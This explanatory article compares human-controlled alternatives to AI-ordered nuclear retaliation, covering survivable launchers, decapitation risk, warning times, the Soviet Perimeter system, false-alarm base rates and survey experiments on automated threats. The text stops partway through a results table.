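# Alternatives to AI-Controlled Nuclear Retaliation: Dispersed and Offshore Launchers, Surviving Command and Delayed Response

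## What does a country need in order to strike back after a surprise attack?

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening the attacker with unacceptable damage in return. The threat can deter a surprise attack only if the victim could still carry it out afterwards, and strategists have spent much of their effort on this problem since the 1950s. One proposal is to let a machine order the retaliation if a country's leaders are dead or have no time to decide. The alternatives, which leave the order to people, include hiding or moving the weapons, placing them at sea or in other countries, preparing successors to act if leaders are killed, and arranging forces so that nobody has to respond within minutes.

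A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to strike back. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions*, a teaching glossary, applies the term to any attack that comes before the adversary's own, but the narrower sense is the useful one here because only such an attack threatens to make retaliation impossible. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's nuclear weapons and command system instead of its cities. Survivability is the chance that a weapon, or the people who command it, can still act after a first strike.

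### Why owning the weapons is not enough

The central claim of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) is that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, was challenging the assumption of many Western politicians and commentators that deterrence would be automatic once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. The essay reached a wide readership through the journal *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959.

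An aggressor learns very little from counting its target's weapons before an attack. Wohlstetter showed this with an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would still be folly if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans only ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter supposed instead that the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself. Even then, he put the chance of one of them surviving at about one in a million. The figure is not a forecast, since it comes from a lopsided hypothetical with a thousand Soviet warheads for every American bomber. Schelling (1980) made the same point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, arguing that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000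 with a 10 per cent chance of survival.

Wohlstetter argued that a retaliatory force must meet six successive requirements, all of them necessary for deterrence. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without intolerable accidents or false alarms. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and communicate the decision. The bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory, they must get through the air defences, and they must destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

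Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder to clear. Wohlstetter thought the Polaris submarine, then still in development, would be particularly good at surviving an attack because it moved and hid. But he expected it, like every other mobile launcher, to have severe problems at the next hurdle, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres on land.

### Losing the weapons and losing the command

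A first strike can prevent retaliation by destroying a country's weapons, or by destroying the leaders, command posts and communications needed to order their use. The second kind, called a decapitating strike, can work even if many weapons survive. For example, a submarine on patrol with working missiles cannot retaliate if its crew receives no order and has no authority to fire without one.

A decapitating strike targets a country's nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3), which consists of the sensors, people and links that detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to the American system: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and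 ready. The links are as much a part of the system as the commanders, and in the early 1960s the United States developed a missile whose payload was a radio, to broadcast launch codes if the leadership could not transmit them any other way.

The American nuclear command network comprises, by some estimates, 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It has to work before, during and after an attack, so the United States keeps the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, as a flying command centre in case those on the ground are destroyed, and another aircraft, the E-6B, to relay orders to submarines.

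Cortino and Murphy describe reliability as an "always/never" requirement. Operators must always be able to carry out a genuine presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off without one. These demands conflict because wider authority to fire and quicker procedures make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but also make an unauthorised or mistaken launch easier.

### How much warning there would be

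A government that detects incoming missiles can try to fire its own before they land. This is called launch on warning, though American documents often call it launch under attack. Alternatively, the government can ride out the attack, absorbing the first strike before deciding whether and how to retaliate. The time pressure that worries advocates of automation comes almost entirely from launch on warning.

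Public estimates of the time available are rough, and they come from people with different purposes. The most alarming are in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), which proposes an American launch system run by artificial intelligence. Fetter, Thies and Mizin wrote *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2024) partly to calm alarm about hypersonic weapons, which fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

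| Weapon | Approximate time from launch to impact | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile from Russia to the United States | 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service; Lowther and McGiffin |
| Ballistic missile from a submarine near the US coast | 15 minutes | Congressional Research Service; Lowther and McGiffin |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle, which a ballistic missile carries aloft | 19 minutes over 6,000 km; 28 minutes over 8,500 km | Fetter and colleagues |
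| Hypersonic cruise missile, under power all the way | 6 minutes | Rich Moore, a RAND engineer whom Lowther and McGiffin quote |

Six minutes is a plausible warning time for a coastal city or a capital near a hostile border or fleet, but not for a missile flying from Russia to the American interior. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to be launched close to its target. Fetter and colleagues note that developers have generally given hypersonic cruise missiles ranges of 1,000 kilometres or less, for use against ships and similar targets.

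Glide vehicles have the range, but they save little time. Over long distances they arrive three to six minutes before a warhead on an ordinary ballistic path, and a ballistic missile on a flattened path would arrive sooner still. Their main effect is to delay confirmation of an attack. Under US doctrine, launch on warning requires confirmation from both satellites that detect the heat of the launch and radars that detect the warheads. Fetter and colleagues worked through an attack from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the American one at Minot, in North Dakota. With ballistic warheads, the radar at Thule in Greenland confirms the attack 9 minutes after launch, and the warheads land at minute 32. The president must order retaliation by minute 23 if all the silo missiles are to escape, which leaves 14 minutes to decide. A glide vehicle flies lower, so the radar doesn't detect it until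 minute 18, and the president must give the order by minute 20, which leaves two minutes to decide.

The drop from 14 to 2 may matter less than it seems to. Russia would need hundreds of glide vehicles to threaten the 400 American silos, and the United States could respond by accepting confirmation from a second set of satellites. But even the older timetable is tight, because assembling advisers, briefing the president and transmitting the order take up some of the time. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

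### Retaliation as a chain

The second and third of Wohlstetter's hurdles, survival and command, can be put as a simple product:

P(retaliation) = P(launchers survive) × P(someone with authority survives) × P(the order arrives)

Here "launchers survive" means that enough of them survive to do the damage the state has threatened. Suppose a hypothetical country has an excellent submarine force but a poorly protected government. There is a 99 per cent chance that enough launchers survive, a 60 per cent chance that someone with authority to order retaliation survives, and a 70 per cent chance that the order gets through. Multiplying these gives about a 42 per cent chance of retaliation, so the country would probably fail to retaliate even though enough of its launchers would almost certainly survive.

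Now suppose the country has money for one improvement. Better submarines would raise the launcher figure from 0.99 to 0.999, removing nine-tenths of the remaining risk to the launchers, but the chance of retaliation would stay at about 42 per cent. A deputy in a separate, safe place, with clear authority to act, would raise the leadership figure from 0.60 to 0.95 and the chance of retaliation to about 66 per cent. Better radio links that raised the communications figure to 0.95 would bring it to about 56 per cent. Raising a factor from p to 1 multiplies the total by 1/p, so the largest possible relative gain in this example is about 1 per cent from improving the launchers and 67 per cent from improving the leadership.

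The numbers are made up, and multiplying them assumes that the three factors are independent, which they are not really. One warhead on a capital may kill the leaders and also wreck the transmitters they would have used. An hour of political warning may get the leaders into an aircraft and the submarines out of port. Strictly, the second factor should be the chance that someone with authority survives if the launchers do, and the third should be the chance that the order arrives if both have survived. If we know only the three separate figures of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.70, the true chance of retaliation could be anywhere from 29 to 60 per cent, depending on whether the failures tend to happen in different attacks or in the same one.

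The factors are also not fixed, because the attacker chooses what to target. Wohlstetter stressed that an enemy can study how a defender performs at every hurdle and design the attack around the weakest, so a state that protects its deputy should expect more effort against its radios. The formula also leaves out willingness, since a surviving leader may decide that retaliation would serve no purpose. It counts failures to retaliate after an attack but not launches when no attack has happened, so a system that always fired would score 100 per cent.

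### How the fear of a surprise attack can cause one

That last kind of failure matters because vulnerable forces endanger both sides. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had turned to nuclear strategy, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two opponents who both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. *The Strategy of Conflict* introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

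Schelling found that such fears need not feed on each other between calculating opponents. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack h, and being the victim of one −h. Each side also has a known probability of attacking without good reason, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. Both sides do best to hold back as long as that probability is below 1 − h for each of them. If it rises above 1 − h for either side, both attack at once. The fears don't build gradually, because worry about the other side's worry adds nothing to the original risk.

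The model shows the importance of h, the reward for surprise. When h is 0.5, peace can survive a suspicion of up to 50 per cent that the other side will attack without reason, but when h is 0.9, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough to cause war. Anything that makes a first strike less rewarding, such as launchers it cannot reach, allows peace to survive more mistrust.

The spiral returns once the two sides depend on imperfect warning. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will tend to demand less evidence before it fires. That makes it more likely to fire by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to lower its own standard of evidence, and the cycle repeats. Each step is sensible for the side that takes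 it, but both sides would be safer if neither had taken any. Schelling used illustrative figures rather than estimates from actual crises, so his argument shows how the spiral can work but not how strong it is.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) describes the trade-off between speed and error in a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. For regional missile attacks, where flight times are short, commanders accept more false reports in order to get warnings sooner. For an attack on the United States, the instruction allows little room for error. In both cases, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but can never reduce it to zero.

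Strategists use "crisis stability" to mean that neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Schelling contrasted it with an Old West gunfight, in which either man could kill the other and whoever drew first had the advantage. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would have much reason to draw first. He concluded that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back, and that secure forces also reduce the need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. He accepted the uncomfortable implications that measures against surprise attack protect weapons before people, and that a missile able to destroy other missiles gives its owner more reason to strike first than one that can only hit cities.

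### What a state can change

Short of handing the decision to a machine, a state can change where its launchers are, who can give the order to retaliate, and how soon that order must come. The location of launchers mainly affects the first factor in the chain, though better-hidden launchers may be harder to communicate with, as Wohlstetter worried about Polaris. To ensure that someone can give the order, a state can name successors, put commanders in aircraft or bunkers, or use predelegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The Soviet Union added a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for the same purpose. A state has less freedom over timing than it may appear to have, because it can safely wait for certainty only if it believes that enough launchers, and someone able to command them, will survive the wait.

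## Why has anyone proposed letting a machine order the retaliation?

The modern case for automation is mainly about time. Lowther and McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, divided the work of an NC3 system into three steps: detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to minutes, and the United States compensated with better sensors and faster communications. By 2019, Lowther and McGiffin doubted that it could keep doing so.

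Proponents argued that Russia was developing weapons that were hard to detect as well as fast. Cruise missiles can fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar, and a Russian firm was marketing a launcher that looks like an ordinary shipping container. A few such missiles might arrive ahead of the main attack and destroy radars, command posts or transmitters. The US president would then have very little time to respond and would depend on the "thin line", the specialists' term for the reduced network that should still work after an attack. So the president might have to choose the responses in advance and leave an artificial intelligence (AI) system to detect the attack, pick the matching response and send the order.

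Automation would solve only part of this problem. A machine can shorten the time between a radar detection and an order, but it cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. If the first missiles destroyed the transmitters, an order from a machine would be as hard to transmit as one from a president.

Lowther and McGiffin had modest expectations of the technology. They noted that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but that nuclear war can't be practised this way. They thought AI was best suited to helping people recognise an attack and choose among planned responses, and expected even this to ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree".

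One proposal lists four options for the United States. It could build a "robust second strike", for example by replacing silo missiles with mobile ones on roads and railways, so that it could absorb a surprise attack before deciding what to do. It could adopt pre-emption, striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could create "equivalent danger" by placing missiles near an adversary's borders or coasts, so that the adversary's leaders also had little time and more reason to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system to order the retaliation.

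Their main objection to relying on a second strike was that many Americans, and perhaps the country's leaders, would die before the United States responded. But a faster response would not save most of those people, because launching American missiles would not stop Russian ones already in flight. At most it could destroy weapons that Russia had held back.

They wrote that the country's choice of option was "not our primary concern". They wanted to persuade readers that the existing plan for modernising American nuclear forces did not deal with shrinking decision time. Matt Field, who covered the proposal for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *Strangelove redux* (2019), nevertheless thought they clearly favoured AI, and five years later they openly said they did.

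### Responses chosen in peacetime

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes how the system would be set up. After an election, in peacetime, the new president would work through a range of possible enemy first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would then enter these choices into the system. According to the article, American presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so at present a president would face the decision for the first time in a real attack.

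The system would have two modes. In manual mode it would process warning data faster than the present network and show the president the option closest to the choice made in peacetime, but the president would still give the order. In automatic mode it would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and authorise the response on its own. A president could switch from manual to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary so, hoping to encourage restraint.

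To guard against error, several algorithms of different designs would perform each task. The result would move to the next stage only if they all agreed; otherwise, a person would step in. The article compares the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that no error passes through the whole stack. It also cites the existing rule that both satellites and radars must confirm a missile launch.

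That rule offers more protection than extra algorithms would, because satellites and radars observe different things, whereas several algorithms that read the same satellite data can all fail if the data are wrong. Calling in a person when the algorithms disagree is sensible, but it brings back the delay in the ambiguous cases where a president would most want more time.

Lowther and McGiffin say that their design does not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would already have chosen a response to each kind of attack. In automatic mode, though, the machine would still determine whether an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled, and a real attack might not closely resemble any of them.

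### How Perimeter works

Both articles take their titles from "Dead Hand", the popular name for the Soviet Perimeter system, and cite it as a precedent. Public knowledge of Perimeter comes from a few former Soviet officers and engineers and the Western writers who interviewed them.

By most accounts, Perimeter is normally switched off, and the leadership would activate it in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the General Staff, Russia's top military command, would do this by sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio bunker south of Moscow.

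Once active, the system would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, using sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure. If it detected any, it would check whether it still had contact with the General Staff. If it did, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that officials were still alive to give orders. If contact was lost, it would transfer the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped develop Perimeter, described these two outcomes to Nicholas Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

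From there, the order would travel by command rocket, a radio-carrying missile like the American one of the 1960s. The rockets would fly over the missile fields, broadcasting launch orders and unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book edited by the researcher Pavel Podvig. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

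The Soviet Union tested this last stage on 13 November 1984. According to Blair's reconstruction, a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but the tracking could not show whether a person or a machine had released the order.

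### Did a fully automatic version ever exist?

Everyone who has described Perimeter agrees that the missiles could fire without their crews once the command rockets were in the air, but they disagree about what would launch those rockets.

In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was "totally automated". The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Soviet arms programmes, gave the crew a larger role. He told Daily Kos in 2009 that Soviet planners had drawn up a fully automatic version, judged it too risky and added a "human firewall". In his account, three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground would have to decide whether to fire the rockets. Yarynich's account also left the last step to people. Ron Rosenbaum reported in Slate that by 2007 Blair was calling the system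 "semi-automatic".

It is unclear how much freedom the officers had. They were a real safeguard if they could refuse to fire, but added little protection against a technical fault if their orders were to fire whenever the system reported explosions and a loss of contact. Their written orders would settle the question, but these are secret.

Soon after the Cold War, former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether their country's retaliatory system could launch missiles without a human decision. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), records an interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces. In December 1992 he said that Russia had a system that would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, even if all the country's leaders were dead. Asked whether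 an earthquake could set it off, he said it was switched on only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same researchers that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that the defence industry's leaders had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then chief of the General Staff, turned it down, and according to Surikov it "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told the Americans that the system existed.

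Two more witnesses disagreed in the same way. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises General Andrian Danilevich's testimony that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped work on them as too dangerous and unreliable. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with defence, said that the sensor trigger was operational by the early 1980s, although the leadership had to switch the system on by hand.

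Surikov is probably the more reliable witness. Engineers have little reason to invent the rejection of their own designs, while Korobushin was answering a question about an American policy of targeting Soviet leaders and had an obvious motive to say that the policy would have failed. The chapter in Podvig's book also concludes that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed an automatic version, but it does not independently confirm Yarynich's account, because it relies heavily on his and Blair's writings to describe the command system. In the original plan, which the Soviets later rejected, the rockets would have launched unless somebody sent a stop order within a set time, and planners worried that the order might not get through.

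### A machine to calm its owners

In the film *Dr Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails as a deterrent because nobody has told the Americans about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too, which makes little sense if its only purpose was to deter the United States.

Yarynich also told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, but retaliation would follow a real attack even if the leadership was dead. Thompson also quoted Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, who said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Perimeter could serve this purpose in secret because it only had to reassure Soviet leaders.

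The reasoning is sound and is the best argument for a dead hand system that waits for nuclear explosions. There is less evidence that it changed Soviet behaviour. Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that the main aim had been to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an American attack, and that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could ride out a first strike and respond effectively. If so, Perimeter gave them a fallback but did not persuade them to rely on it.

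It has not removed the fear of short flight times either. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, said in a November 2018 interview that Perimeter had been modernised, and that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emption if the United States stationed missiles in Europe. The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translated the interview.

In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, alluded to Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, according to Axios's *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two "nuclear submarines" to take up position "in the appropriate regions". The US Navy and the Pentagon would not say whether any submarine had moved,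 according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025).

Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in *Trump Moves "Nuclear" Subs* (2025) that the submarines Trump moved were almost certainly attack submarines, which run on nuclear power but no longer carry nuclear weapons. American ballistic missile submarines did not need to move, because their missiles have a range of 7,400 miles and can reach Russia from anywhere in the Atlantic. Three days after the announcement, the Kremlin played it down and urged calmer language about nuclear weapons, Shelton reported in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (2025).

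Medvedev only alluded to a dead hand, and Trump answered with a military gesture. Cancian and Park concluded that the gesture had not changed the nuclear balance, but the exchange is a small piece of evidence against the hope that announcing a dead hand during a crisis would encourage restraint.

### From warning aid to automatic launch

"Automation" covers several different designs, and some of them are uncontroversial. Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, answered the 2019 proposal in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) and wanted more automation in intelligence work. In 1962, American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis was over. Software that connected them in time could have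 warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that there might be nuclear warheads there.

The table arranges the designs by how much they leave to people.

| What the machine does | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts intelligence and warning data | Whether an attack is under way, and how to respond | O'Brien's proposal for intelligence work |
| Also suggests a response | Whether to accept the suggestion | Manual mode in Lowther and McGiffin |
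| Carries an order to the missiles and fires them | Whether to give the order | Perimeter's command rockets |
| Detects nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, then passes authority to a crew | Whether to switch the system on, and whether to fire | Perimeter as Yarynich and Hoffman describe it |
| Makes the same checks, then fires | Whether to switch the system on | The trigger that Surikov designed |
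| Fires when sensors report incoming missiles | Which response fits each scenario, and whether to switch the system on | Automatic mode in Lowther and McGiffin |

Few of these designs need modern AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that nuclear forces have for decades used automated systems that follow if-then rules written by hand by engineers. Perimeter's checks are rules of this kind. Such systems can be very reliable in predictable conditions but often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee.

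The last two designs both fire without a human decision at the time, but on very different evidence. Surikov's trigger would have fired only after nuclear explosions at home, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The American automatic mode would fire on reports of missiles in flight, and such reports have been false before. It would do so whether or not the president was alive and able to decide, so it is an automatic form of launch on warning. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin presented the same contrast as an advantage of their system. They described Perimeter as only a "dead man" switch, whereas their system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

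### The first objections, and Lowther's answer

O'Brien's main objection was that the new Russian weapons had changed very little. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could strike a port but could not reach the headquarters of American nuclear forces in Nebraska. It might destroy a submarine base, but some American ballistic missile submarines are always at sea. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington since the Cold War, and the United States had responded by spreading its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites. O'Brien thought Russia wanted the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

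Calculations by Fetter and colleagues suggest that hypersonic glide vehicles reduce warning time. O'Brien was too relaxed about these weapons, which he described as slower than ballistic missiles over long distances and therefore as a source of extra warning time. The lost time is a problem for launch on warning from silos, but it does not threaten a submarine on patrol.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country with a secure second strike can probably absorb changes in the speed of attack "because you always have the ability to retaliate". O'Brien suggested commanding the submarines with mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air. The United States could also send its submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, which contains the captain's orders in case the government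 no longer exists.

Lowther replied in October 2019, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He complained that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of the four options and the provocative title was meant to draw attention to a neglected subject. He had a point about the neglect, since the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) still called the modernisation of American NC3 long overdue.

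Lowther also thought critics held machines to a standard that people do not meet. Stress, groupthink and bias affect human judgement, and the world has avoided nuclear disaster through layers of safeguards rather than perfect individuals. An AI system would need similar layers. He expected AI's 2019 limits to recede within a decade, and AI has improved very quickly since. But better software alone would not make the evidence of an attack more complete, and a person who can question that evidence is one of the existing safeguards.

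Lowther argued that the command system might fail before anybody could use the submarines. He feared that an attack would disable both the peacetime network and the "thin line" before the president had assessed the situation and given an order. This is the most serious part of his case, but it is also a reason to protect commanders and radio links, or to give the crews instructions in advance. A machine that decides faster would help if the links had only a few minutes left, but not if they were already gone.

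Horowitz and colleagues expected that the countries with the most doubt about their ability to retaliate would be the most willing to accept the risks of automation. The Soviet Union fits this description. Its leaders feared an American first strike, and it depended heavily on land-based missiles, partly because its geography made submarines harder to deploy. In 2019, even the most worried American strategists did not expect an enemy to find the country's submarines, so the case for an American dead hand rested almost entirely on the weakness of the US command system.

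## What would full automation add, and what would it risk?

A fully automatic system would fix the part of the chain that worried Lowther most, because killing the president would not stop it. It would choose a response in seconds and fire when a surviving leader might hesitate or refuse. The best argument for such a system is that it might deter an attack and never have to fire, since an enemy who knew how it worked would gain much less from attacking the leadership.

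How much full automation would add depends on what else the country could do. The hypothetical country described earlier has a 42 per cent chance of retaliating. Giving a well-protected deputy the authority to act would raise that to 66 per cent, and a machine that always survived and always fired would raise it to 69 per cent. On these made-up figures, the deputy provides nearly all of the machine's benefit. Even with the machine, the radio links would still fail three times in ten, and a real machine would need a building, a power supply and working sensors, all of which an enemy could attack.

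### Why most alarms would be false

Surprise nuclear attacks are extremely rare, which is a serious problem for any machine that fires on warning. Suppose that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 a year and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. Suppose also that each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm that passes every check. These are invented numbers, but they describe a very reliable system. In 10,000 years it would sound about eleven alarms, and ten of them would be false. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore about 9 per cent:

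P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Changing the assumptions shows which improvements matter.

| Assumptions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 a year | 50% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 100,000 a year | 91% |
| In a crisis, the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100 | 91% |
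| In a crisis, the chance of attack and the chance of a false alarm both rise to 1 in 100 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more trustworthy, while detecting more attacks has almost no effect. The crisis figures matter because Lowther and McGiffin would have the president switch to automatic mode only when an attack looked likely. That is a fair reply to the example, and it makes an alarm ten times as trustworthy. But a crisis also brings exercises, dispersing aircraft, jamming and hacking. If these make false alarms ten times as common, an alarm is no more likely to be real than false.

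Supporters could also reply that the machine would make attacks rarer by deterring them. On the original numbers, though, a machine that deterred every attack would prevent one war in 10,000 years and start ten by acting on false alarms. People who launch on warning can make the same mistake, so the comparison depends on how many false alarms they catch. Such a machine would lead to fewer wars only if the people it replaced would have acted on more than nine in ten false alarms.

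Nobody knows the true rate at which false alarms would cause a launch. None has done so in the roughly 65 years since the first missile-warning radars began work. That record is compatible with an annual rate of 1 in 1,000 but also, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with one as high as 1 in 22. The record also comes from machines and people working together, so it does not directly measure how a machine would do alone.

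### What people knew in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning computer. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which were tracking no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

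On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. A faulty 46-cent computer chip was inserting random numbers of missiles into messages that should have reported none. The totals changed erratically, as they would not in a real attack, screens at different headquarters did not match, and the sensors had detected no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. It had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that he attributed the warning to computer error and did not report it up the chain of command as an attack. If he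 had, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, so he was an important safeguard but not the only one.

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are weaker evidence against Lowther and McGiffin's design than critics sometimes suppose. It requires both satellites and radars to confirm an attack, so a directly connected machine would probably not have fired in 1980 or 1983. The 1979 alarm is stronger evidence against the design, because exercise data imitate a real attack and a computer working from them could have found every source in agreement. The officers did better because they could contact the sensor sites. Engineers can build in a check for any fault they know about, but a person may also recognise one that nobody foresaw. None of the three alarms would have triggered a system like Perimeter, which fires only after detecting nuclear explosions.

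People can also bias a machine by giving it data that reflects their own fears. In the years before Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators mainly supplied data that fitted their existing belief in American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

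Keeping a person in the final step does not remove the danger, because people tend to trust a computer's conclusions too readily (automation bias). An officer in Petrov's position who had used a dependable AI system for years might believe it. In the example above, automation bias raises the share of false alarms that people let through, and a crew that never overruled the machine would offer no protection.

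Hacking is a separate risk, since an attacker could try to trigger or prevent a launch. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran war games with officers, officials and academics, in which some groups could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many of these groups did so, and that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of them launched a nuclear attack. A system can be attacked even if it is disconnected from the internet, as the United States and Israel showed when their Stuxnet software damaged an Iranian nuclear plant.

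### The same machine in the hands of an aggressor

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter attacks. Joshua Schwartz, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz tested whether it could also help an attacking country. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, two with members of the public and one with members of parliament (MPs).

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everyone first read a warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. The nuclear threat had two versions. In the human version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO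 missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that Russia had switched the system on. Each member of the public read one of these two versions, while the MPs read both in random order.

Explicit nuclear threats worked better than the vague warning, whether or not they were automated. In the first survey, the share of respondents who thought Russian nuclear use likely rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

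| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
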